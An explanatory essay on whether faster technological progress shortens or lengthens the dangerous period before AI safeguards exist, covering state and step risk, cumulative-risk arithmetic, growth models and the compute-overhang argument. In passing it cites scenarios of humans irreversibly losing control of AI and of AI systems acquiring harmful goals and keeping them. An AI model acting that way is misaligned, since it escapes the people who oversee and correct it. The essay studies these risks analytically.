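# Does faster technological progress shorten or lengthen the dangerous transition to advanced AI?

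## What is the dangerous period, and what could "faster" mean?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies want to build systems that match people at most work that needs human thought, such as writing software or planning an experiment, and some want to go well beyond that. The abilities that would make these systems useful would also make some of them dangerous. For example, a system that can help design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. Protections against such harms take time to build, and researchers disagree over whether faster technological progress would make the dangerous period before those protections are ready shorter and safer or longer and worse. They disagree partly because "faster" can mean several different changes.

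The dangerous period is the time between the arrival of AI capabilities that could cause catastrophe and the arrival of adequate safeguards. A safeguard is anything that keeps a capability from causing catastrophe, whether a technical protection, such as a method for detecting engineered viruses early, or a law, institution or habit. Technological progress starts the period, but ending it may depend on technology, politics or both. If adequate safeguards exist before the capability does, there is no dangerous period.

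The start and end of the dangerous period are both imprecise. A capability may stay inside one laboratory for a year before outsiders get hold of it, so an accident there becomes possible well before widespread misuse does. Whether safeguards are "adequate" is a matter of judgement, since none removes all danger, and the term makes sense only as a level of remaining risk that is low and stays low. Speaking of a single period is also a simplification, because there is more than one dangerous capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists several challenges of very rapid AI progress, including a takeover by the people who control the most capable systems and new weapons such as drone swarms. These dangers start and end at different times, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

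### The idea of a perilous time

The idea that humanity must get through one especially dangerous period predates the current concern about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined planets where a technological species discovers the laws of nature and soon gains the power to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some of these civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what he called the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan attributes the difference to luck and prudence, and doesn't mention speed. He also pointed out that the technology that enables a species to wipe itself out is the same technology that first enables it to travel to other planets, which offers a possible way out of the danger.

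The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), called the present "the hinge of history" and thought that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord dated the start of that period to the atomic bomb, which first raised the risks humanity poses to itself above natural risks such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and catastrophe, cite an estimate that puts the natural risk below one in 870,000 a year. They also accept Thorstad's objection that writers on the time of perils have mostly asserted that the danger will one day pass, with little argument. The objection applies to AI too, because the danger will pass only if adequate safeguards are possible.

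Sagan and Parfit were writing about technology in general, on a timescale of centuries. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the question to AI and to a much shorter timescale. He compared AI progress to a train and human-level ability to just one station on the line, "Humanville", which he thought the train would probably speed through without stopping.

### Three changes that go by one name

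Bostrom's train could run faster in more than one sense. It could reach Humanville sooner, meaning an earlier arrival date, which is when developers first reach a given level of AI. Much of the literature calls arrival dates "timelines". Suppose that human-level AI comes five years sooner than expected and that every later advance follows at the intervals it would have had anyway. Society then has five fewer years to prepare before human-level AI arrives, but the same amount of time between later advances.

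"Faster" could also mean shorter milestone gaps, where a milestone gap is the time between one important level of AI capability and the next. A common measure of these levels is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The gaps that have drawn the most attention are those of the takeoff, the stretch from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In this literature, a "slow takeoff" means long milestone gaps, not a late arrival date, so one can consistently hope for an early arrival and a slow takeoff. The arrival date and the length of the gaps may also affect each other. One argument for an early start concerns compute overhang, existing computing power that developers could quickly turn to AI, causing a jump in capability.

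Finally, "faster" may refer to all technology at once, including protective technology. Economists usually mean this by technological progress, and it is the meaning most favorable to speeding up, because vaccines arrive sooner along with the pathogens they protect against. It is unclear whether anyone can speed up all technology so evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their analysis with this meaning, but they remark that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging pathogen engineering may lower pandemic risk more than any general change of pace. A policy that gives AI developers more chips and does nothing for anyone else is also faster progress, but an argument about all technology together does not automatically apply to it.

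### Dangers of waiting and dangers of moving

The value of speed depends on how the danger arises. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, a family living in a house with faulty wiring risks a fire every night, so repairing it in March instead of June spares them three months of risk. Transition risk comes from taking a technological step, however much time is spent before or after it. Carrying a wardrobe down a narrow staircase is dangerous in this way, and waiting a month makes it safer only if the family uses the time to find straps and someone to help.

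Bostrom's term for transition risk is "step risk". The entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to his book but notes some earlier mentions. According to the entry, state risk gives a reason to leave the vulnerable condition as soon as possible, whereas step risk creates no presumption for or against postponing or prolonging the transition. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. That seems right for the moment when a developer first switches on a system of unknown power. Conference slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, use almost the same example, the building of an AI with unknown but immediate impact, alongside experiments in a frontier virology laboratory. The label fits less well when a widely available system lets any competent group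 make a pathogen. That is a state risk, which lasts until someone removes the vulnerability, so the dangerous period contains both kinds of risk.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's chapter on strategy, reports that he judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI itself. On this view, little is lost by waiting, and faster progress in computer hardware looks undesirable on balance because it brings machine intelligence sooner and leaves less opportunity to respond during the transition. The same summary records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations among some 10^22 detectable stars, so something may stop nearly all civilisations before they become visible. A runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers, which suggests that the obstacle is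 something else and may come before AI. If so, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. The argument is speculative, but it shows that anyone who favours an early arrival has to argue that the years before AI are risky. Bostrom returned to the timing of superintelligence in a 2026 working paper, which *Bostrom on AI development* (Mindplex, 2026) describes as a marked change from his earlier caution.

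### Adding up the danger

Two quantities make it possible to compare a short, intense danger with a long, mild one. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, or, on a graph of the hazard rate against the calendar, the area under the curve. If X stands for cumulative risk, the chance of survival is

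S = e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

A hazard rate of 1% a year for six years gives X = 0.06 and a 94.2% chance of survival. When X is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, but it is not a probability and can grow without limit. A century at 1% a year gives X = 1 and a chance of survival of about 37%.

A shorter dangerous period is not always safer, because X, the area under the curve, depends on the hazard rate as well as the length of the period. Three years at 3% a year give X = 0.09 and a 91.4% chance of survival, which is worse than six years at 1%. Haste could raise the hazard rate because developers may test each system less before building the next, and the systems in use before safeguards are ready may be more powerful. Competition can add to the pressure, since a developer with a two-month lead over its nearest rival may hesitate to spend six months on testing. Moving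 faster also does not in itself reduce transition risk, because the world still takes all the same dangerous steps.

### A worked example

In an invented example, technology starts at level 0 in year 0 and advances by 1 unit a year. Danger starts at level 4, so the dangerous period begins in year 4. If technology advances by 2 units a year from the start, the period begins in year 2. Its length then depends on what ends it.

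(a) Suppose protective technology ends the danger once technology reaches level 10. At the original speed this happens in year 10, after 6 years of danger. At double speed it happens in year 5, after 3 years of danger.

(b) Suppose instead that institutions will be ready in year 10 whatever happens, perhaps because a treaty takes effect then. At the original speed, the dangerous period again lasts 6 years, from year 4 to year 10. At double speed, it lasts 8 years, from year 2 to year 10.

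(c) Suppose institutions need 5 years from the onset of the danger. The period then lasts 5 years at either speed, but at the faster speed technology moves 10 units past the threshold in that time instead of 5.

The length of the period does not show what gets worse in case (c). To show this, suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year for every unit by which technology has passed level 4. The table gives each result at the original speed, then at double speed.

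| What ends the danger | Length of period | Units past the threshold at the end | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Protective technology at level 10 | 6 → 3 years | 6 → 6 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 84% → 91% |
| (b) Institutions ready in year 10 | 6 → 8 years | 6 → 16 | 0.18 → 0.64 | 84% → 53% |
| (c) Institutions ready 5 years after onset | 5 → 5 years | 5 → 10 | 0.125 → 0.25 | 88% → 78% |

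Doubling the speed from the outset both brings the onset forward and shrinks the gaps between milestones, and these changes have separate effects. If the onset moves to year 2 but the pace stays at 1 unit a year, protective technology still takes 6 years to end the danger, while the wait for the treaty grows to 8 years. If the onset stays in year 4 and the pace doubles only from then on, protective technology takes 3 years, while the wait for the treaty stays at 6. The smaller gaps therefore account for all the shortening in case (a), and the earlier arrival accounts for all the lengthening in case (b). Earlier arrival alone doesn't shorten the period in any of the three cases. Anyone defending it needs some further mechanism, such as a smaller compute overhang or a public that prepares sooner because it encounters AI sooner.

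Case (a) also assumes that protective technology speeds up along with everything else. If only AI capability doubles its pace and protective technology still advances 1 unit a year, the dangerous period starts in year 2 and ends in year 10, as it does with the treaty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of this kind, in which safety improves on a schedule independent of technological progress and faster technology raises cumulative risk.

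Case (c) depends on response time, the time from the first sign of a danger to a working safeguard against it. In that case, institutions notice nothing until the danger has begun. If they instead see the first sign at level 2, they are ready in year 7 at the original speed, after 3 years of danger. At double speed, the sign comes in year 1 and the danger begins in year 2, so institutions are ready in year 6, after 4 years of danger. The danger lasts longer because faster progress shortens the warning from 2 years to 1.

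Many real dangers will need both protective technology and working institutions. Suppose that the period ends only when technology has reached level 10 and institutions have had 5 years from the onset. At 1 unit a year, technology takes longer than institutions, and the period lasts 6 years. At 2 units a year, institutions take longer, and it lasts 5. Under the same hazard rate, cumulative risk rises from 0.18 to 0.25 even though the period is a year shorter. Cumulative risk is lowest, at 0.15, when technology advances at 1.2 units a year and both requirements take exactly 5 years. Below that pace, speeding up reduces risk because technology arrives sooner. Above it, institutions still need 5 years, so speeding up only puts more powerful systems into the same period.

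## Does passing through dangerous technology faster lower total risk?

When protective technology speeds up along with everything else, the world gets through each dangerous stage sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled this idea formally. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. A covers both dangerous and protective technology, so the hazard rate can rise at some levels and fall at others. Technology passes through the levels in a fixed order, and only the speed can change.

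### Adding up risk level by level

One can add up cumulative risk by level of technology instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, and faster progress means less time at each level. In symbols,

X = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA,

where h(A) is the hazard rate at level A and v(A) is the speed, in units of technology a year, at which the world passes that level. Suppose that a stretch of 10 units has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year throughout. At 1 unit a year, the world takes 10 years to cross it, which adds 0.05 to cumulative risk. At 2 units a year, the crossing takes 5 years and adds 0.025. All the other levels contribute what they would have contributed anyway, so the total falls.

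Crossing a dangerous stretch faster lowers total risk even if the next stretch is more dangerous. Suppose the next one has a hazard rate of 2% a year. People who hurry through the first stretch face that rate sooner, but they would have had to cross the second stretch anyway, and they spend no longer in it than they otherwise would. The hurry may still look like a mistake to them, an impression that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "illusion of risky growth" in their conference slides.

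A burst of progress can instead raise cumulative risk if a slowdown follows and puts technology back on its old schedule. In the meantime, the world has more advanced technology than it would otherwise have had, which adds risk if the more advanced level is more dangerous. For example, a company could raise total risk by rushing to build a dangerous AI system and then waiting two years for safeguards.

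### A permanent halt

If technology stops advancing for good, cumulative risk keeps growing forever, however low the hazard rate is. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner had made the same case to general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, arguing that stagnation is the risky choice and that growth leads to safety.

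This argument is weaker against a temporary pause. At 0.1% a year, two extra years at the present level add 0.2 percentage points to cumulative risk, which even a small improvement in safeguards could outweigh. The argument also assumes that only technology affects the hazard rate. Without new inventions, people could still dismantle weapons and sign treaties, and if they kept doing so, the hazard rate might fall towards zero.

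Speed may also make no difference to the final outcome. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes change that. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/A per year, cumulative risk is infinite when A grows as 1 + t, where t is time in years, but it is only 1 when A grows as (1 + t)^2, which gives a 37% chance of survival. But where catastrophe is certain either way, acceleration can make it happen sooner. Someone who cares mostly about the next few decades may therefore have reason to slow down, even in a model where speed cannot reduce the chance of long-term survival.

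### Richer societies pay more for safety

The formula for X gives no reason to expect the hazard rate will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may continue to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, without such a reason, anyone who speeds up progress for the sake of safety is acting on "blind hope". They answer that safety is a luxury, and people buy more of it as they get richer.

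To model this, they let A also stand for the most that society could consume, and x for the share of this that it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is then

h = c · A^α · x^β,

where c sets the overall scale. The exponent α is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, which means that society can always offset the danger. If it keeps its consumption constant and spends everything it gains from new technology on safety, the hazard rate falls.

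An imaginary planner chooses x at each date to maximise expected wellbeing, giving less weight to the future than to the present. While society is poor, people value extra consumption highly and have less to lose, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in models of pollution.

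Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5 and present consumption is about nine times the level at which life is no better than death. Unlimited consumption would then be worth only 1.5 times as much as present consumption, so the planner should refuse to gamble for it if the chance of extinction is above one in three.

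When γ is above 1, the planner's sacrifices eventually make the hazard rate fall by a steady percentage each year, so cumulative risk is finite. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. In both of these cases catastrophe is certain, even though the planner acts optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values above 1, partly because economists' estimates of γ tend to be in that range.

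With an optimal planner, acceleration lowers risk in two further ways. It brings forward the wealthier years, when society spends more on safety. And if people expect faster growth, they have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner adopts stricter policy before the growth arrives. Both effects work through stricter policy, so the model is not an argument against regulation. The authors make this point about the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has attacked calls for heavy AI regulation. They write that their paper does not support him if he believes society should never give up much consumption for safety.

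The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's on this point, though he considered it the best available argument that the dangerous time will pass, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He objected that the model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from the growth of technology itself, and richer people's willingness to consume less may do little about those. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to this criticism. It does let technology raise the hazard rate directly, but their reply also depends on assuming that β is larger than α, so that society can always spend enough to restore the safety that new technology removes. That seems plausible for factory emissions, but less obviously true for the knowledge of how to make a pathogen, since no amount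 of spending makes people forget it. If β is not larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero, however fast technology advances.

### How much a ten-year leap is worth

The simulation begins in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches the present in year 75. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. It peaks at close to 0.18% around year 100, when the planner first gives up some consumption. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, starting from today, is about 65%.

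Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead today. The world skips the risk of those ten years, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The effect is in the direction that supporters of faster progress expect, but it is small. A policy that cut the hazard rate by a tenth at every future date would raise the chance of survival by nearly 3 percentage points, about four times as much. The leap is also an extreme case, since nobody can skip ten years of technological development in an instant.

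The decline after the peak is also slow. With the paper's settings, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Once the planner has begun to act, a society with twice the wealth has a hazard rate only about 13% lower. These numbers are not a forecast, because several of the settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see. But they do show that greater wealth lowers risk over centuries, whereas many people expect the most dangerous stage of AI to last years or even months.

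Slow growth can be as fatal as no growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage, then under the simulation's settings, survival would be possible only if that power were above 5. Below that, the hazard rate would still fall, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

### When the danger comes from the step itself

Everything so far concerns state risk. With transition risk, the sum changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Faster progress then has two opposite effects. It multiplies the hazard rate by more, and it reduces the time over which the hazard lasts. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed through a stretch of technology multiplies the risk of that stretch by

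2^ζ × 1/2 = 2^(ζ−1).

The value of ζ depends on how running dangerous experiments at the same time affects their total risk. If ζ is 1, two experiments carry the same total risk whether developers run them together or one after the other. If ζ is above 1, running them together is more dangerous, perhaps because the same few experts have to watch both. If ζ is 0, speed does not affect the hazard rate and only state risk remains.

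The last column of the table assumes that the planner adjusts policy optimally. It uses the simulation's values for β and γ and applies to a brief acceleration after the planner has begun to give up consumption.

| ζ | Risk of the stretch at double speed, policy unchanged | Risk at double speed, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves | Halves |
| 1 | Stays the same | Falls by 43% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls by 34% |

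The economist Charles Jones has developed two models in which ζ is in effect 1. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology is like a pull of the trigger. The total risk depends on how many times people pull it, and pulling faster changes only the timing. Jones (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A summary of a lecture he gave that year (Markus' Academy, 2023) describes a planner who must decide whether to use AI, which could bring enormous economic gains but also extinction.

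Jones's question is therefore how far to go, and speed matters little to the answer. If γ is above 1, his planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops, because the remaining gains in consumption are too small to justify taking the risk again. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! that otherwise argues for speed, notes an important exception in Jones's work. People might reasonably accept more risk if AI could help them live longer, since the benefit would directly offset what they stand to lose, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

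If all the danger comes from new steps, stopping is much more attractive than it is under state risk, because a world that takes no more steps is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, but point out that it does not make slow progress safe, because a world that moves slowly without stopping still takes every step eventually.

The planner's response explains the difference between the last two columns of the table. Faster progress raises the hazard rate, so the planner spends more on safety at each moment. With this extra spending and the simulation's settings, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ is above 5.

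That result depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the danger from every virology laboratory, however many are active, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Testing AI systems probably involves some of both kinds of measure. A company can reuse a method for detecting deception on its next system, but it still has to examine each system separately. The authors say that their model exaggerates the benefit of shared measures and is not a thorough study of transition risk.

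The result also applies only once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is about 25 years away. Until then, an acceleration raises transition risk whenever ζ is above 1, just as it does without a policy response. Real governments already spend something on safety, and small changes to the model would let spending begin while the hazard rate is still rising. Those changes don't show how closely governments' current behaviour resembles the planner's.

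### The speed with the lowest risk

Most real dangers combine state risk and transition risk, which suggests that the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* centres on this speed. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

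2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes a passage on how faster growth can increase transition risk while reducing state risk. This happens if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The best growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose, for example, that existing technology carries a hazard rate of 0.4% a year, and that developing new technology adds 0.1% a year times the square of the speed of development. The risk from each new unit of technology is then the total hazard rate divided by the speed.

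At speed 1, each unit carries a risk of 0.5%, of which 0.4 percentage points come from waiting and 0.1 from the step. At speed 2, the risk falls to 0.4%, half from each source. At speed 4, it is back at 0.5%, but 0.4 points come from the step. The safest speed is 2. If the hazard rate of existing technology were only 0.1% a year, the safest speed would be 1, and as that hazard rate approached zero, the safest speed would also approach zero.

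2PM goes much further, claiming that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk and that executives should accelerate through danger. The quoted passage does not support this. It rules out a permanent halt as the safest course when there is state risk, but it leaves open whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast. For AI, the answer depends on how dangerous existing systems are and how sharply haste increases the danger of building new ones. Someone who thinks today's systems are fairly safe and rushed successors would be very dangerous can accept the passage's argument and still want AI companies to slow down.

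### Safeguards that follow the calendar

In the models above, safeguards come either from technology itself or from a planner who responds to it. In the counterexample that Trammell and Aschenbrenner give to their own thesis, safeguards follow the calendar instead, like the treaty in the earlier worked example. The hazard rate is

h = A · x, with x = (1 + t)^−2 and A = (1 + t)^k.

Here x is an index of the danger that remains after policies and protective tools take effect. It falls over time regardless of A. The power k determines how fast dangerous technology grows. Multiplying x by the level of dangerous technology gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k−2). Cumulative risk over all future time is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

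| Growth of dangerous technology, k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 0% |

Moving from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 reduces a small chance of survival to zero. The hazard rates are unrealistically high because the example is only meant to show what is possible, but the direction of the effect is clear. Stagnation, which made catastrophe certain when technology alone set the hazard rate, is now the safest scenario in the table. The world becomes safer without any new dangerous technology, so developing it faster has no benefit.

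In the same example, the effect of acceleration depends on whether safeguards speed up too. If k starts at 0.5, doubling the speed of both dangerous technology and safeguards cuts cumulative risk from 2 to 1 and raises the chance of survival from 14% to 37%. If dangerous technology doubles in speed but safeguards keep their old schedule, cumulative risk rises to about 2.6 and the chance of survival falls to 8%.

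Faster AI progress probably lies somewhere between these two cases. AI systems can help design vaccines and find faults in software, which speeds up some safeguards. They do much less to shorten the interval between elections or the time governments need to agree on a treaty.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of accounting to AI. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. State risk comes from operating the current system, and transition risk comes from building a stronger one, with ζ in effect equal to 1. But a developer that slows down can use the time for safety research, which reduces both kinds of risk for every later system.

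Gan's scenario takes most of its central numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. This equals a cumulative risk of 1.386, which Gan splits evenly between operating AI and building it. To isolate the argument for speed, suppose that the developer took 36 months but had learned no more about safety by the time it reached each level of capability. The risk from operation would double, and the chance of losing control would rise to about 87.5%, a substantial increase.

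Taking more time can lower total risk, however, if safety research continues during that time. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the first system in the period is not very dangerous to operate. What the developer learns in those 12 months reduces the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%, although a pause at a more dangerous stage would add more risk.

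These results are not independent evidence that pausing works. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a strict regime of safety checks, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce that figure. As he says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The comparison is still useful because both calculations use the same hazard rates. Slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe in one and nearly halves it in the other, and the difference comes from what the developer learns in the extra time.

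### Would governments respond as the planner does?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism about policy depends on assuming a planner who acts for everyone. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risk, objected to this assumption when Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of his model on a forum (leopold 2019, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*). Shulman argued that governments don't make decisions this way, because rivalry between states and the fear of conquest drive spending on dangerous technology, and people feel that fear however rich they are.

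A state that builds more nuclear weapons may make itself safer from its enemy while adding to a danger that the whole world shares. If both states become twice as rich, they can afford more safety but also larger arsenals. A planner for the whole world would pay only for the safety. Competition between AI developers creates a similar problem.

The objection matters because some people who argue for speed accept extra danger now in return for greater safety later. Another reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that faster growth seemed to raise risk over the first 100 years in the draft's results. That may be worth accepting if wealth later leads governments to take safety seriously, but otherwise the world gets little in return for a century of extra danger. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the earlier model written with input from Trammell, judged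 some common objections weak and others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the paper.

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of Shulman's point. They cite a 2024 paper in which he and Elliott Thornley argue that policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who give little weight to the distant future. They accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration. But they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that growth would otherwise bring.

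A late government response does more harm when the dangerous period is short. In the simulation, the hazard rate stays substantial for centuries, so governments that respond 20 years late can still do most of the good that the planner would have done. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a government that responds two years late misses the whole dangerous period. Society would also have little time to become richer and more willing to pay for safety, unless AI itself raised incomes extraordinarily fast.

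Some failures would also be impossible to correct later. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect existential risk to rise and then fall as societies get richer, unless something such as poor coordination prevents the fall. They warn that if powerful AI systems acquire harmful goals early and keep them, people may be unable to reduce the risk afterwards, even once society is rich enough to pay for safety.

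## Does an earlier start make the later stages slower?

The models above change the speed of progress at every stage. Another argument for moving early concerns only the later stages. On this view, AI will improve more gradually if it arrives early than if it arrives late. Society would then have fewer years to prepare before AI arrives but more years between later milestones.

### The case for early and slow

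AI can arrive early or late, and the takeoff can be slow or fast, which gives four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff (long milestone gaps) | Fast takeoff (short milestone gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | Little time to prepare, much time to adjust | Little time to prepare or adjust |
| **Late arrival** | Much time to prepare and adjust | Much time to prepare, little time to adjust |

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the company's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", according to the full text reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Anyone free to choose both would presumably prefer a late arrival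 and a slow takeoff, but Altman gave two reasons to expect a slow takeoff to go with an early arrival. Developers might find it easier to coordinate early on, and there would be less of a compute overhang.

According to the overhang argument, an early start would make the transition safer because later progress would be more gradual. Computer chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If developers reach human-level AI early, they will need almost all the computing power they can get. Further improvement will depend on new chips, so capability will rise about as fast as the industry can build them. If developers reach the same level much later, a great deal of computing power will already exist for other purposes. Whoever finds the right method can switch that hardware to AI straight away, and capability will jump. A gradual rise is safer because each system is only somewhat more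 powerful than the last, so the methods that controlled the last one are more likely to work again.

Supporters who have worked the argument out more fully concede that a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be even better, but claim only that a slow takeoff is more likely after an early arrival. They think waiting gives more chances for a sudden increase in available computing power, from a breakthrough in chip technology, a rush of investment or the end of a ban on large training runs. They also believe that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Otherwise, it would make little sense to give up time before takeoff in exchange for a slower one.

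Critics reply that a company has some influence over when AI arrives, but that the pace afterwards depends mostly on the technology. A developer that hurries in the hope of a slow transition may therefore get one that is both early and fast. Altman himself expected that even a transition that started slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages, as AI sped up its own development.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

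The disagreement is partly about what "overhang" means. In Altman's argument, it most naturally means idle hardware. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and AI research stops completely for ten years. When research resumes, the same budget buys 16 times as much computing power. A system that would once have filled a data centre now needs only a sixteenth of a new one built on the same budget, so its owner can run 16 copies or train something much larger.

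Other writers use "overhang" to mean room to grow. If a developer reaches human-level AI with a $100 million training run and could raise $10 billion for the next one, it can multiply its computing power a hundredfold by outbidding other users for chips, even if none are idle. There may also be room to improve the algorithms. The first human-level system will probably be inefficient, and any better methods researchers discover later will work on existing machines.

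With the second meaning, the conclusion reverses. If AI arrived early, developers could still multiply their spending many times over. If it arrived late, they would already be near their spending limit, and further progress would have to wait for cheaper chips.

The size of either kind of overhang depends on more than when AI arrives. Developers might work steadily for ten years and reach human-level AI at the end, or do nothing for ten years and then succeed almost at once. AI arrives in the same year in both cases, but only the second leaves a large stock of unused hardware.

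Participants in an online debate about the argument made the same point with two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and then carried on as before, AI would arrive 20 years later, but the takeoff would be no faster, because nobody would have built any chips in the meantime. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AI would arrive extremely early and the takeoff would last about a day. Whether delay speeds up the takeoff, or acceleration slows it down, therefore depends on what is delayed or accelerated.

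### Before and after the spending boom

*Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) divides the growth of AI training into two phases. During the "ramp-up", training runs grow because developers spend more on them and each dollar buys more computing power. The ramp-up ends when a training run costs as much as the richest developer is willing to pay. After that, growth comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware.

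If AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives after the ramp-up in spending, larger training runs today could lead to a slower takeoff, because developers will have no room left to increase their spending. If it arrives during the ramp-up, faster progress mainly makes it arrive sooner. Developers can still increase their spending a lot afterwards, so the takeoff will be about as fast as it would have been.

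An invented example shows how much this timing matters. Cheaper chips add 1 unit of capability a year. A spending boom adds another 2 units a year for six years, after which spending stays at its new level. Two milestones are 6 units apart, and the boom starts in either year 0 or year 5.

| Levels of the two milestones | Boom starts in year 0 | Boom starts in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 15 | Years 3 and 5 (gap of 2 years) | Years 6.3 and 8.3 (gap of 2 years) |
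| 18 and 24 | Years 6 and 12 (gap of 6 years) | Years 9.3 and 12 (gap of 2.7 years) |
| 24 and 30 | Years 12 and 18 (gap of 6 years) | Years 12 and 18 (gap of 6 years) |

With milestones at 9 and 15, developers reach both during the boom. Starting the boom earlier brings both forward by 3.3 years but leaves the gap between them unchanged, so society loses time to prepare and gains nothing in return. With milestones at 24 and 30, the boom ends before developers reach the first, so its starting date doesn't affect when they reach either.

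OpenAI's argument fits the middle row. The early boom brings the first milestone forward by 3.3 years but leaves the second in year 12, so that time shifts from preparation to adjustment. This happens only because the milestones fall around the end of the boom.

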